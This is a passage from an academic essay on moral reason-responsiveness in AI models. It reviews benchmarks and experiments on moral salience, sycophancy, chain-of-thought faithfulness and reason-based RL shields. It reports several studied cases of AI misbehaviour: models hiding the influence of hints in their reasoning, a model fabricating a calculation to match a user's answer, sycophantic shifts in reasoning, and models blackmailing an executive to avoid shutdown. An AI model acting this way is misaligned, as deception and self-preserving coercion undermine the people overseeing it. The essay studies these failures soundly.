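Some of the things that sway people may be morally relevant, too. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examines changes of context known to reverse human verdicts, including how close the people involved are to each other. A father who rescues his own daughter before a stranger is arguably responding to a reason. Anyone scoring a model on such a case must first decide whether he is right.

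### When nobody points out what matters

A written dilemma usually contains little except what matters. In the editor's inbox, by contrast, the doctor's letter lies among invoices and complaints about the app. Kilov and colleagues suspected that standard tests leave out the hardest part of the task, which is picking out what matters, and they ran two experiments to check.

Each experiment used 12 short cases and six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models and a group of ordinary people listed the morally relevant features of each case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a verdict and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers two at a time, with no official solution to judge them against.

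The researchers turned these comparisons into a score β for each model, with the human answers at zero. The score gives the chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the human one:

P(model preferred) = e^β / (1 + e^β)

The first experiment took its cases from published research. Four of the six models were significantly better than people at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with a score of 0.33, which means that assessors preferred its answer about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

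In the second experiment, the researchers adapted unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time no model beat the human answers at identifying what mattered, and three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.14 to −0.35, or from about 53% to 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.21 and DeepSeek V3 scored −0.14. The models still did about as well as people at explaining why the features they had found mattered and at reaching a conclusion.

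One would expect this pattern if models respond to moral features that the text highlights and often miss the ones it doesn't. But the new cases were less explicit than the old ones, and the models couldn't have seen them before. The drop could therefore come from poor detection, a lack of memorised answers, or both.

The researchers compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to the same case, so the models lost to a good human answer rather than a typical one. This doesn't explain the reversal, because the researchers did the same in both experiments.

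Kilov and colleagues added professional philosophers to the second experiment, and assessors rated the philosophers' answers no better than ordinary people's on any task. Philosophers may be no better at everyday moral questions. It is also possible that the assessors couldn't recognise better answers, which would make their verdicts on the models less informative.

### Scoring the reasoning

Grading answers against criteria written by experts can help avoid the assessors' limitations. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *MoReBench*, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, and in others an AI must decide for itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about the dilemmas, such as mentioning a particular person's interests or explaining a trade-off. Another language model then checked which criteria each answer met.

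The researchers scored the chains of thought of 14 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on half of the dilemmas. Averaging their results by model gives these figures:

| What the criteria assess | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Setting out a clear process | 53.6% |
| Identifying what is relevant | 52.7% |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1% |
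| Weighing considerations logically | 47.9% |

(The paper's text gives lower averages for harmlessness and logic, 77.5% and 41.5%, which don't match its own results by model.)

The contrast between harmlessness and logic is not enough to show that the models learned to sound harmless without learning to weigh reasons. An answer can be harmless by leaving things out, but the other criteria require it to include things, so a brief chain of thought loses points even if the model could have said more. For models whose developers keep the full chain of thought private, the researchers had to score a summary. Experts also wrote answers to 30 of the dilemmas that were meant to be high-quality, but these scored only about 0.53 to 0.55 out of a possible 1.

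In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) object that the experts' task was to list everything a good answer might consider, while the models' task was just to answer. So they had models write lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. The lists from Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% of what the experts had included, compared with 70.9% for its ordinary answers. GPT-5.4's lists covered 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%. They also found that 44% of the experts' lists broke the benchmark's rule about generality, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

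They have a good case that *MoReBench* underestimated what models can identify. But Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, captured 85.7% in the same exercise, although its ordinary answers scored only 54.1%. If a small model does almost as well as the best ones, listing considerations may be too easy to test receptivity well. A model can list a consideration just because dilemmas of that type usually involve it. The exercise also presents each case as a dilemma, so it doesn't test whether a model would notice the doctor's letter among the invoices.

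The format of an answer can lower a model's score. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models either the premises or the conclusion of a philosophical argument and asked them to supply the rest. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and superfluous claims. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, partly because they listed too many claims. In a follow-up with five models, the researchers tried telling them how many premises to give and explaining what counts as an argument. Each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68 in the format that suited it best.

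Choosing the best format for each model after the fact exaggerates the improvement. With one format for all five models, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58. There is no human score for comparison, and the grading model's scores agreed only moderately with a human grader's. In the follow-up, removing the source text barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them, apparently because they had already learned these well-known arguments. This result favours the sceptics, since reciting an argument from memory doesn't show that a model can recognise the same reason in a new case.

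### Counterargument and deference

A receptive agent should change its mind when it learns something that matters. If a manager tells the platform's agent that the subscriber's doctor has chosen these videos as part of her treatment, the agent ought to reconsider its refusal. If the manager says only "I still think you should send them", the agent has learned little beyond what he wants, yet it might change its verdict in the same way.

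Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, studied such changes in 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas. They used newer models than most of the other researchers did: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Neither this study nor Zhu and Lazar's covers the successors that the companies have since released. Neither study repeats the test with hidden features, so they don't show whether the newer models would do better on it than the six that Kilov and colleagues tried. In Tennant, Henke and colleagues' study, a simulated user described a dilemma, gave one consideration on each side and asked what to do. Another model rated the final advice from −1, "definitely do not do it", to 1, "definitely do it".

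None of the four models met every criterion, but they did well on irrelevant additions, and talk about the weather did not change their advice. Relevant new considerations did change it, by as much as 0.66 on average for everyday dilemmas. In one example, a model advises the user to expose unethical practices at a resort, and the user replies that she has no WiFi and is leaving in two hours.

That comparison resembles the minimal-pair test, in that relevant changes had a large effect and irrelevant ones had none. However, small talk is easy to ignore, and having no WiFi makes the plan difficult but not wrong. The new consideration also always opposed what the model had just advised, so a model that gave in to any objection would have shifted its advice too.

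In another part of the experiment, the user said at the start which option she preferred and gave no reason. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards her preference by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, far less than new considerations could move them. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant change. So the models probably weren't just agreeing with whatever the user seemed to want, although stating a preference in advance puts less pressure on a model than objecting to its answer.

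In some cases a stated preference moved the advice by as much as 1.5, three-quarters of the whole scale. A small average shift can therefore hide large changes in the advice for no good reason.

Someone else's opinion can be a reason to think again. The manager may have met the subscriber and know something that isn't in her file, and on a hard question it may be sensible to become less confident when a thoughtful person disagrees. But treating disagreement as evidence doesn't usually lead a person to discover new arguments for what the other person wanted. Tennant and colleagues found that models used more language justifying the user's preference after the user had stated one, especially the models whose verdicts moved furthest. They call this "moral deliberative sycophancy", because the model adapts its reasons as well as its verdict.

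Evidence from the Reddit forum is mixed. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, an earlier study found that models agreed with both sides' conflicting accounts of the same quarrel in nearly half of cases. Yet when van Nuenen and Sachdeva added the sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to a post, the narrator often received more blame. The models weren't deferring to the narrator there, but they weren't obviously responding to moral reasons either, because innocent people say the same thing.

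The order of the considerations also mattered when the user raised them in separate messages. All four models gave more weight to whatever came last. Swapping the order reversed the advice on whether to act between 13% and 22% of the time, depending on the model. Perhaps the models took the later message as a hint about what the user wanted, but the order doesn't change how strong the reasons are.

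Engineers could tell openness from deference by varying the reason and the pressure separately. In one version of the conversation, the doctor's recommendation appears in the subscriber's file and nobody mentions it. In another, the manager insists on the videos but offers no new information. A third version combines the two, and a fourth has neither. An open agent changes its verdict when the recommendation is in the file, whether or not anyone insists, while a deferential one follows the manager. The engineers should also try a manager who wants the agent to refuse, in case the agent gives in only to people who share its caution.

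An agent that never gives in isn't necessarily open to reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's preferences best, but in dilemmas about what an AI should do, it also hardly responded to new considerations in favour of acting, moving only 0.15 on average, though it still responded to considerations against. This might be rigidity or caution. One of those dilemmas is about whether a research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children, and a careful agent could reasonably want more than a user's word before doing that. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same consideration with better evidence. If its advice then changed, that would suggest it had been cautious about an unverified claim.

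## Whether the reasons a model recognises govern what it does

Suppose the platform's AI agent finds the doctor's letter among the invoices, writes that the subscriber's illness is a good reason not to send her dieting videos, and sends them anyway. It seems to have recognised the reason, but it hasn't shown that it can act on reasons. Fischer and Ravizza hold that this ability, which they call reactivity, is "all of a piece", so they count a single reaction as enough to show it.

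### Whether one reaction is enough

Alfred Mele tested this claim with an imagined man called Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years and makes him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred fears fire even more than going out, so if his house had been burning that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. Because he would have gone out in that one situation, he counts as reactive to reasons, and so is apparently responsible for staying at home.

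Fischer and Ravizza accept this result in *Replies* (2000). Fred's fear is strong but not irresistible, so he differs from someone whose brain a manipulator controls. They add that a person can be responsible for something without being blameworthy for it, and they wouldn't blame Fred. They suggest that a theory of blame could explain why partly by the fact that it would take a fire to get him out.

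The philosopher Michael McKenna objects to weak reactivity on similar grounds. He suggests making the reactivity condition strong enough to deal with such cases while still requiring less reactivity than receptivity, though he admits that it is hard to say how much less. Requiring more situations in which the agent would act differently wouldn't be enough by itself. Suppose Edwina helps Edward, and would have refused only if he had been wearing a Yankees hat, singing a Beatles song or smelling of garlic. She is no more reasonable than if only one of these odd details would have made her refuse.

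Fischer later said he could accept a stronger condition, with "spheres of responsiveness" in which reactions to very remote situations might not count. He thinks this is consistent with his claim that an agent who can react to one reason can react to any, since reacting may still be very difficult in a particular context.

Fischer and Ravizza's claim has some appeal for people. The ability that would let Matilda stop waltzing for $1,000 seems to be the same one she would need to leave for her mother's sake. The claim is much less safe for a learned system, whose abilities can be uneven. Developers might train an agent on thousands of examples of refusing illegal requests and none of refusing requests that would harm someone's health. The agent could then refuse every illegal request and write well about eating disorders, while its ability to write about them had no effect on which videos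 it sends. As Todd and Tognazzini point out, the claim makes local deficits in reactivity impossible, but we should test a trained agent to find out whether it has one.

Random sampling makes Fischer and Ravizza's single-situation standard even easier to meet by accident. Suppose engineers run the same request 1,000 times with the illness in the file and 1,000 times without it, and the agent declines 3 times in each set. It sometimes declines, but not because of the illness. If it declined 30 times with the illness and 3 times without, the illness would have a weak effect on its choice. If it declined 600 times with the illness and 3 times without, the effect would be beyond doubt. The standard does not distinguish between these last two cases.

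We have to infer a person's general capacity to react to reasons from a few actions, because we can't put them through the same situation a thousand times. Engineers can do that with an AI agent, and can measure separately how it reacts to illness, law and managers' orders. So they don't need to assume that an agent that reacts to one kind of reason can react to the others.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

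When the agent does decline, it usually says why. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the considerations that produced the answer. An agent might instead cite the subscriber's health when it declined because of the risk of a lawsuit.

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a question twice, the second time with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

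Some switches happen by chance rather than because of the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions, but switches to the same answers on 4 of 100 when the engineers repeat the questions without hints. The hint then accounts for about 36 switches. If the model mentions the hint in its chain of thought in 9 of those, it disclosed the hint's influence about a quarter of the time.

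The early experiments used models that are now very old. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models began to favour the first option, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models wrote out their reasoning only because they were prompted to, so one might have hoped that models trained to reason at length before answering would mention such influences more often.

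Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two such models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. One kind of hint presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access, which is a fairly obvious reason not to use it. When the models did use it, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

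Both models have since had several successors, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The hints also gave the whole answer, which a model can adopt without any reasoning. A chain of thought may be more reliable when the model needs it to work something out, such as how a doctor's letter and three months of viewing records fit together.

A model's moral explanations also vary with whether it gives them before or after its decision. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can spare only one of two groups. Prompts asked for the reasoning either before or after the decision. Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types, each either *consequentialist* (about outcomes, such as saving the most lives) or *deontological* (about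 duties and fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable).

The share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones was 0.052 when the reasoning came before the decision (roughly 53% consequentialist) and 0.230 when it came afterwards (roughly 62%). On these averages, the reasoning before decisions was close to evenly split, although Samway and colleagues describe it as favouring deontological principles. The shift towards consequentialist reasons after a decision is clearer than any overall preference for one kind of reason.

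The two sets of reasons came from separate runs, and the decisions differed as well, so the experiment can't show that the models decided on one set of grounds and then justified themselves on another. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group and 0 means never doing so, the models scored 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they decided first, so the later explanations were often for different choices. Samway and colleagues also found that reasons written beforehand generally better predicted whether a model saved the larger group. They think this suggests that such reasons are more faithful, but say that they can't establish causality.

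### What a change inside the model could show

Engineers can also test the chain of thought by editing it. Suppose they delete the sentence about the subscriber's illness and let the agent continue. If it now sends the videos, the sentence had some influence on its decision. If it still declines, the sentence may have played no part, or the agent may have picked up the illness directly from the file. Engineers can't tell which from this test, and they can't use it to find a consideration that the agent never wrote down.

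Changing the model's internal states can help with both problems. In an invented example, the agent has declined 100 requests, citing the subscriber's health each time, but engineers suspect that it was responding to the company's legal risk. They find one internal direction that represents illness and another that represents legal risk, and rerun the requests with each removed in turn. If removing the illness direction turns 78 refusals into approvals, removing the legal-risk direction turns 9, and removing a random direction turns 6, then the agent probably acted on the reason it gave. If the figures for illness and legal risk were reversed, the agent would have used the same words but would resemble Semler's man who holds back a sexist joke only to keep his audience.

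The engineers can also make the opposite change, copying the internal state produced by the mention of the eating disorder into a run where the file mentions only a broken wrist. If the agent then declines, the state that represents illness is enough to change what the agent does. Decoding studies don't show whether such a state has this effect.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a case of hidden reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it, together with an answer the user said he had got. The model wrote out what looked like an honest calculation that happened to reach the user's answer. By tracing its internal activity, the researchers found that it had worked backwards from that answer to choose an intermediate figure that would lead there.

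These methods can also mislead. If an agent has two reasons, each enough on its own, removing one would change nothing, but removing both would. The direction that engineers label "illness" might also carry a general tone of alarm. A model pushed into a state that no real input would produce may behave in ways that reveal little about its usual reasons. Engineers should therefore trust an internal test more when its result agrees with what happens when they vary the file itself.

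### People misreport their reasons too

People are also unreliable about why they act. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to pick the best. Forty percent picked the pair furthest to the right and 12% the pair furthest to the left. The shoppers talked about the knit and the weave, and nearly all of them denied that position had affected their choice. Psychologists call this *confabulation*, giving a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour.

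We still hold people responsible when they confabulate their motives. Suppose the human editor drops a cookery presenter because she dislikes his accent, but sincerely believes that viewers have grown bored with him. She is wrong about her motive but still responsible for dropping him, since she could have noticed that the viewing figures were good and kept him on. Likewise, an unfaithful chain of thought doesn't show that a model can't respond to reasons, though we lose one kind of evidence about which reasons it responds to.

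The shoppers gave false explanations, but they were choosing between identical stockings, so they weren't ignoring any good reason to prefer one pair. If one pair had been full of holes, most of them would presumably have rejected it wherever it lay on the table. If a model followed planted hints even when they pointed to something plainly harmful, and explained each choice fluently, it would be ignoring good reasons as well as confabulating.

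Unfaithful explanations are a greater problem for answerability. When the subscriber asks the agent why it stopped her videos, she wants its actual reasons so that she can dispute them. If the agent gives her a different reason each time and none of them affected its decision, she can refute every one without changing what it does.

### When judgement and allocation come apart

Even when a model's verdict is faithful, the model may not act on it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested whether models act on their verdicts in decisions about scarce medical treatment. Two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, and Patient B drank heavily, smoked or took drugs. The researchers tested 12 models from five families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 versions. They compared the models'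 answers with those of people in an earlier study.

The models and the people agreed that patients like B are responsible for their behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. But in a separate set of cases about who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people gave it to Patient A, while the model versions with extended reasoning did so only 9.4% of the time and the others 24.7%. Most versions nearly always chose to decide at random.

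The models didn't judge that responsibility ought to settle who gets the kidney. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the claim that deciding on the basis of Patient B's behaviour would be unfair at 5.6, while people rated it at 3.9. Had the models thought that responsibility should settle the matter, their choices would show a striking failure of reactivity. Many doctors would agree with the models. A surgeon may be sure that a drunk driver caused the crash and still operate on whichever casualty needs her most, because she doesn't think it is a hospital's job to punish anyone.

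Hosseini and colleagues mostly read their results this way, and call the models internally consistent. Later they describe a "deficit" in translating moral knowledge into action, which doesn't fit that reading, because a model that believes in equal chances and picks at random is acting on its belief.

Hosseini and colleagues also examined the chains of thought. In most cases where a model rated the patient highly responsible but chose at random, it acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. Given the experiments with hints, this alone is weak evidence. But the models still preferred equal chances when the researchers reworded the random option as flipping a coin, and when they asked about the kidney without any questions about responsibility. Training that discourages discriminatory answers may have produced the preference. The researchers doubt that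 this is the whole explanation, partly because the models call the alternative unfair, though the same training could easily have taught them to say that too.

A comparison that gets less attention provides better evidence of reactivity, because the models recognised an excuse and some of them acted on it. The cases varied whether Patient B could have known that the behaviour was dangerous. When B hadn't known and had no easy way to find out, the models held B much less responsible, and their allocations changed as well. The versions without extended reasoning gave the kidney to Patient A 37.4% of the time when B had known the risk, and 12.6% when B couldn't easily have known. People's ratings and allocations barely changed.

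These were all answers to a questionnaire, and no patient's treatment depended on them. An agent managing a real waiting list would face incomplete records, a target to meet and pressure from staff, any of which might stop it from doing what it says is fair.

### When an agent helps with what it condemns

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* comes closer to testing conduct. It uses acts that most people condemn even though they harm nobody, such as the one in its title. Psychologists use cases like these to study moral dumbfounding, in which people insist that something is wrong but can't say why. GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 condemned the acts slightly less than people do. Like people's verdicts, theirs followed how bothersome an act seemed rather than how harmful it was.

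The researchers then had GPT-5 work as an agent and asked it directly for help with such acts. It consistently condemned the acts but often helped anyway. It always refused control requests that showed explicit malice.

The refusals show that the agent could act on a recognised reason at least sometimes, which is all that weak reactivity requires. The cases where it helped are harder to interpret. Someone can think an act is wrong without thinking that she ought to obstruct it. A librarian who disapproves of eating pets might still find a reader the book he wants, because she thinks the decision is his. GPT-5 may have been doing something similar, or its verdicts may have had no influence on what it did. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking the agent beforehand whether *it* should help. If it said no and then helped, its conduct would have contradicted its verdict.

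Hosseini and colleagues mention other studies in which models' stated values diverge from their choices in described scenarios. The question of what exactly the model endorsed applies to those studies too.

A more direct conflict appeared in *Agentic Misalignment*, where Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. Unlike the librarian, some of the models condemned what they were about to do. They wrote in their chains of thought that blackmail was unethical, and then sent the threat. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few alternatives, so the 96% doesn't measure how often such models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

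### Weakness of will

People often act against their own judgement about what they ought to do, which philosophers call *weakness of will*. Matilda, for example, says she really ought to go to her mother but keeps dancing. People are still responsible for what they do out of weakness of will, since otherwise anyone who acted against their own judgement would have an excuse.

A model that writes "this is unethical" and sends the threat might be weak-willed in this sense. It might also have judged that avoiding shutdown mattered more, which would make it ruthless rather than weak. Or it might have written the sentence only because such sentences usually come at that point in stories about blackmail. The first two would be compatible with moderate responsiveness, provided that the model sometimes does otherwise for a reason. The third would mean that the model hadn't recognised the reason, so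 it would be neither weak nor ruthless. Changing the model's internal states could help distinguish these cases by showing whether a representation of the wrongness of blackmail was active and making the threat less likely.

Weakness also has to be different from incapacity, and Fred's case shows how hard it is to tell them apart. Fischer and Ravizza rely on the difference between a strong urge and an irresistible one, but nobody can tell from a single action which of the two a person had. A woman who keeps dancing after hearing that her mother has sprained an ankle, but would leave if it were a heart attack, is giving in to a temptation she can resist. She would be in a different condition if she kept dancing whatever happened to her mother, even if she said the same regretful things.

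Engineers could apply the same comparison to the platform's agent when it acknowledges the subscriber's illness and still sends the videos. They could make the illness more serious in steps, from a past diagnosis to a relapse to a hospital admission, and count how often the agent sends the videos at each step. A rate that fell from 90% to 40% to 2% would suggest that the agent gives too little weight to health but can act on it. If the rate stayed at 90% while the agent expressed more concern in its chain of thought at each step, the concern would have no effect on whether it sent the videos, and calling the agent weak-willed would be a mistake.

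## How reason-responsiveness could be built

If the concern an agent expresses has no effect on what it sends, the reasons it can describe are not connected to its actions. Engineers can try to build that connection by writing the reasons down as rules that limit what the agent may do, or by having the system predict harm and subtract that harm from the quantity it maximises. They can also train a language model on principles and the reasons for them, then test whether it acts accordingly.

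### Horty's logic of reasons

The philosopher John Horty models a reason as the premise of a *default rule*, a rule that holds unless something overrides it. In "if someone is drowning, rescue them", the drowning is the reason to rescue them. A default theory consists of background facts, default rules that link a fact to a conclusion (here an obligation), and priorities among the rules.

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use this logic to control a simulated delivery robot. The robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as it can. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot steps onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. Two rules apply:

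- **Wait rule:** if a person is on the bridge, wait.
- **Rescue rule:** if a person is drowning, rescue them.

Suppose a woman is drowning and a man on the bridge blocks the way to her, so the robot can't both wait and rescue. Horty's method is to look for sets of rules that an ideal reasoner could accept. Given the facts and a set of accepted rules, a rule is

- *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the accepted rules,
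- *conflicted* if the facts and those conclusions exclude what it recommends, and
- *defeated* if a triggered rule with higher priority recommends something incompatible.

A rule *binds* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A set of rules is acceptable if it contains exactly those that bind when the reasoner accepts the set.

With no priority between the two rules, the robot could accept the wait rule alone. That rule then binds, and the rescue rule is conflicted because waiting excludes rescuing. By the same reasoning, the robot could accept the rescue rule alone. It can't accept both, because each excludes the other, and it can't accept neither, because then both would bind. So there are two acceptable sets of rules, and the logic doesn't determine which one the robot accepts.

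If the rescue rule has priority, the robot can no longer accept the wait rule alone, because the rescue rule defeats it. That leaves only the set containing the rescue rule. The man on the bridge is still a reason to wait, though, and the robot must follow both rules whenever it can. We ordinarily think of outweighed reasons this way.

Unlike human weighing, a fixed order of priority can't represent several minor reasons that together outweigh a major one, unless someone adds a separate rule for the combination. Horty also describes theories in which the priorities depend on reasons and so can change with the circumstances, but the robot uses fixed priorities.

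### A robot that revises its reasons

The robot learns to make deliveries by reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually finding out which earn the most numerical reward. A robot that did only this would learn the fastest route and push aside anyone in the way. Baum and colleagues therefore put a filter, which they call a moral shield, between the learner and its surroundings. At each step, the shield works out which obligations are binding, removes every action that doesn't fit them, and lets the learner choose from the rest.

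The robot starts with no rules and learns them from a judge, who could be a human observer. In the example, it has learned both rules but no priority between them when it encounters the drowning woman and the man on the bridge.

1. Two sets of rules are acceptable, so the robot picks one at random. Suppose it picks the wait rule.
2. Moving south is the only way to begin a rescue, and it is also the one move that waiting forbids. The shield removes it. The robot can still move in the other three directions, pull someone out of an adjacent square or stand still, and it stands still.
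3. The judge tells the robot that it should have rescued the woman because she was drowning.
4. The robot checks whether it has a rule linking drowning to rescue. It does, so it only adds a priority, placing that rule above the one it acted on.
5. The next time the same facts hold, only the rescue rule is acceptable, and the robot heads south.

If the robot had lacked the rescue rule, it would have got the rule from the judge's complaint. In either case, the judge gives a reason as well as pointing out the mistake, so one correction covers every later situation with the same facts.

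But the robot can't question the feedback it gets. If a second judge said the robot should have waited because of the man, the procedure would also rank the wait rule above the rescue rule, and each rule would then outrank the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work. The procedure would accept a cruel rule as readily as a kind one, so the robot can't reject unfair criticism, as an accountable agent must be able to do.

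### What the experiments found

The 2024 paper contains no experiments. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a version of the robot and tested it on a seven-by-seven grid. In this version, the wait rule became a duty not to push anyone off the bridge. That duty is a constraint the robot can satisfy while making its delivery, but rescuing someone is a separate task. So when the duty to rescue takes priority, a separate neural network trained only for rescues controls the robot.

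The robot first trained its networks, then went through 100 episodes with a judge. In 1,000 test episodes, it always delivered the package, and it rescued someone in all 631 episodes in which a person ended up in the water. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times. It detected a conflict between its duties in exactly 44 episodes, so the pushes seem to have come from the priority it had learned.

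The judge in these experiments was a program containing the two rules and the priority between them. The results therefore show that the robot can copy a small theory and act on it, but not that it could learn from people, who disagree and change their minds. Dargasz eventually wants human judges, perhaps including ethicists, and warns that feedback based on public opinion might give the robot's morality no better foundation than popularity.

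Another set of tests began every episode with the conflict. A collision now pushed the man into the water only half the time, and the woman had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. In 1,000 trials, the robot saved her 761 times and pushed him into the water 456 times. When the chance of drowning rose to 30% per step, it saved her only 413 times and pushed him into the water 450 times. Its priorities stayed the same because its theory contains facts such as "someone is drowning" but no probabilities.

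Dargasz sees an advantage in this, since a rise in the risk of drowning from 10% to 11% shouldn't suddenly reverse what the robot does. But she accepts that a large enough change might matter morally. A lifeguard who knew he would probably arrive too late would have less reason to knock someone else into the water on the way. The robot can't take account of that difference, so it has a gap in receptivity that no amount of practice with its present theory would close.

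The experiments also showed that a robot can have an obligation without knowing how to fulfil it. The judge expected the robot to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the network that guards against pushing had learned only to avoid colliding with people, because its training penalised only collisions. The judge also wanted the robot to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network went to the nearest person, because it was rewarded for getting people out of the water quickly. The robot and the judge had the same rules, but a hand-written reward function determined what counted as following them.

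### Who supplies the facts, and what responds to them

The designers supply a labelling function that attaches the label "person in the water" to the situation, and the robot applies its rules to that label, so it never has to find out that anyone is drowning. The equivalent for the video platform would be giving the agent the label "eating disorder, relevant" instead of a mailbox with a doctor's letter among the invoices. Receptivity is mostly a matter of picking out what matters, and the design relies on something else having already done that.

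A language model would be a natural source for the labels. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to almost any kind of agent, with an AI therapist as the main example. One module reasons about which types of action are permissible, a second contains the ordinary agent, which chooses what to do, and a guard enforces the first module's conclusions. An advisor corrects the system by saying what it should have done and why. The paper illustrates the architecture with scenarios and mentions two small implementations, but leaves a proper empirical evaluation for later.

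A therapist's obligations concern actions such as "assess the risk of self-harm", while a language model produces text. Some part of the system has to decide whether a given paragraph counts as assessing the risk, which Jahn and colleagues acknowledge is difficult. If a language model makes that decision and also supplies the facts, the explicit theory relies for both on the sort of judgement it was meant to make transparent. People could still inspect and dispute the theory's rules, which is a benefit.

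One might object that the filter responds to reasons but the learner doesn't. Dargasz ran a relevant experiment on a map with two bridges, one permanently blocked by a person. A delivery network trained without the filter had learned to take the blocked bridge. With the filter switched on, the robot kept trying to enter that bridge and completed none of its 1,000 deliveries. After retraining with the filter on, it took the other bridge and completed all of them. The network had learned that one route didn't work, but nothing in its training indicated that a person would get hurt there. If someone removed the filter, the network would have no reason of its own to avoid pushing people.

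Other designs change the learner itself. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a framework called AJAR, which has several judges, each assigned one moral value. The judges weigh the arguments for and against what the learner did and convert the result into a score, and the learner updates its behaviour to earn higher scores in future. The judging therefore has a lasting effect on the learner, although the learner receives only the score and not the arguments.

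The objection is weaker if we judge the whole agent as installed, since the filter is as much a part of the robot as the learner is. The complete robot acts differently when someone is drowning, and it treats one consideration as outweighing another, which a smoke alarm can't do. But it lacks understanding. If a woman were trapped in a burning shed, the robot would go past with its package, because no rule mentions sheds and it has no idea why drowning is bad. The old objection that no list of principles captures moral judgement applies more directly to this robot than to a trained network, even though the robot's list can grow.

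### Putting harm into the objective

Engineers can give the system a harm model instead of writing rules. The model has to estimate who each option would affect, how likely each person is to end up worse off than they would otherwise have been, and by how much. The system then subtracts a weighted harm estimate from each option's score, as in the choice between videos A and B.

A reward can penalise harm even if the system has no separate model of harm. Dargasz trained a comparison robot with a single network and a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing people. Over 1,000 episodes on the original map, it delivered every package, pushed nobody, and carried out a rescue in all 874 episodes where someone fell in. It did better on these measures than the robot with explicit reasons. It had learned that it had time to let the man get off the bridge and still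 reach the woman. It had also learned where people always fell in and went there early to wait, whereas the robot with explicit reasons had often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

Dargasz calls this overfitting, meaning that the robot had learned the peculiarities of one map. The robot was right to use information about how long a person can stay afloat, which is surely relevant to what one ought to do, but it couldn't detect when that information had gone out of date. On a different map, she moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge. A comparison robot had carried out rescues in all 877 episodes that called for one, but after the change it did so in only 61 of 791. The robot with explicit reasons also kept heading for the old spot, but it recovered once she replaced its rescue network, while the comparison robot needed a new reward and complete retraining.

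It needed a new reward because the right weight on harm depends on the surroundings. An algorithm calculated the smallest weight that would make ethical conduct the most rewarding policy. On the original map, the weight was 0.53 for a robot that always starts in the same place and 3.56 for one that might start anywhere. The second weight is higher because in one position the robot is about to complete its delivery and has to turn back for someone in the water. On a larger map with three bridges and four people, the calculation hadn't finished after two hours. A video platform has far more situations than any of these maps, so nobody could calculate its weight with this algorithm.

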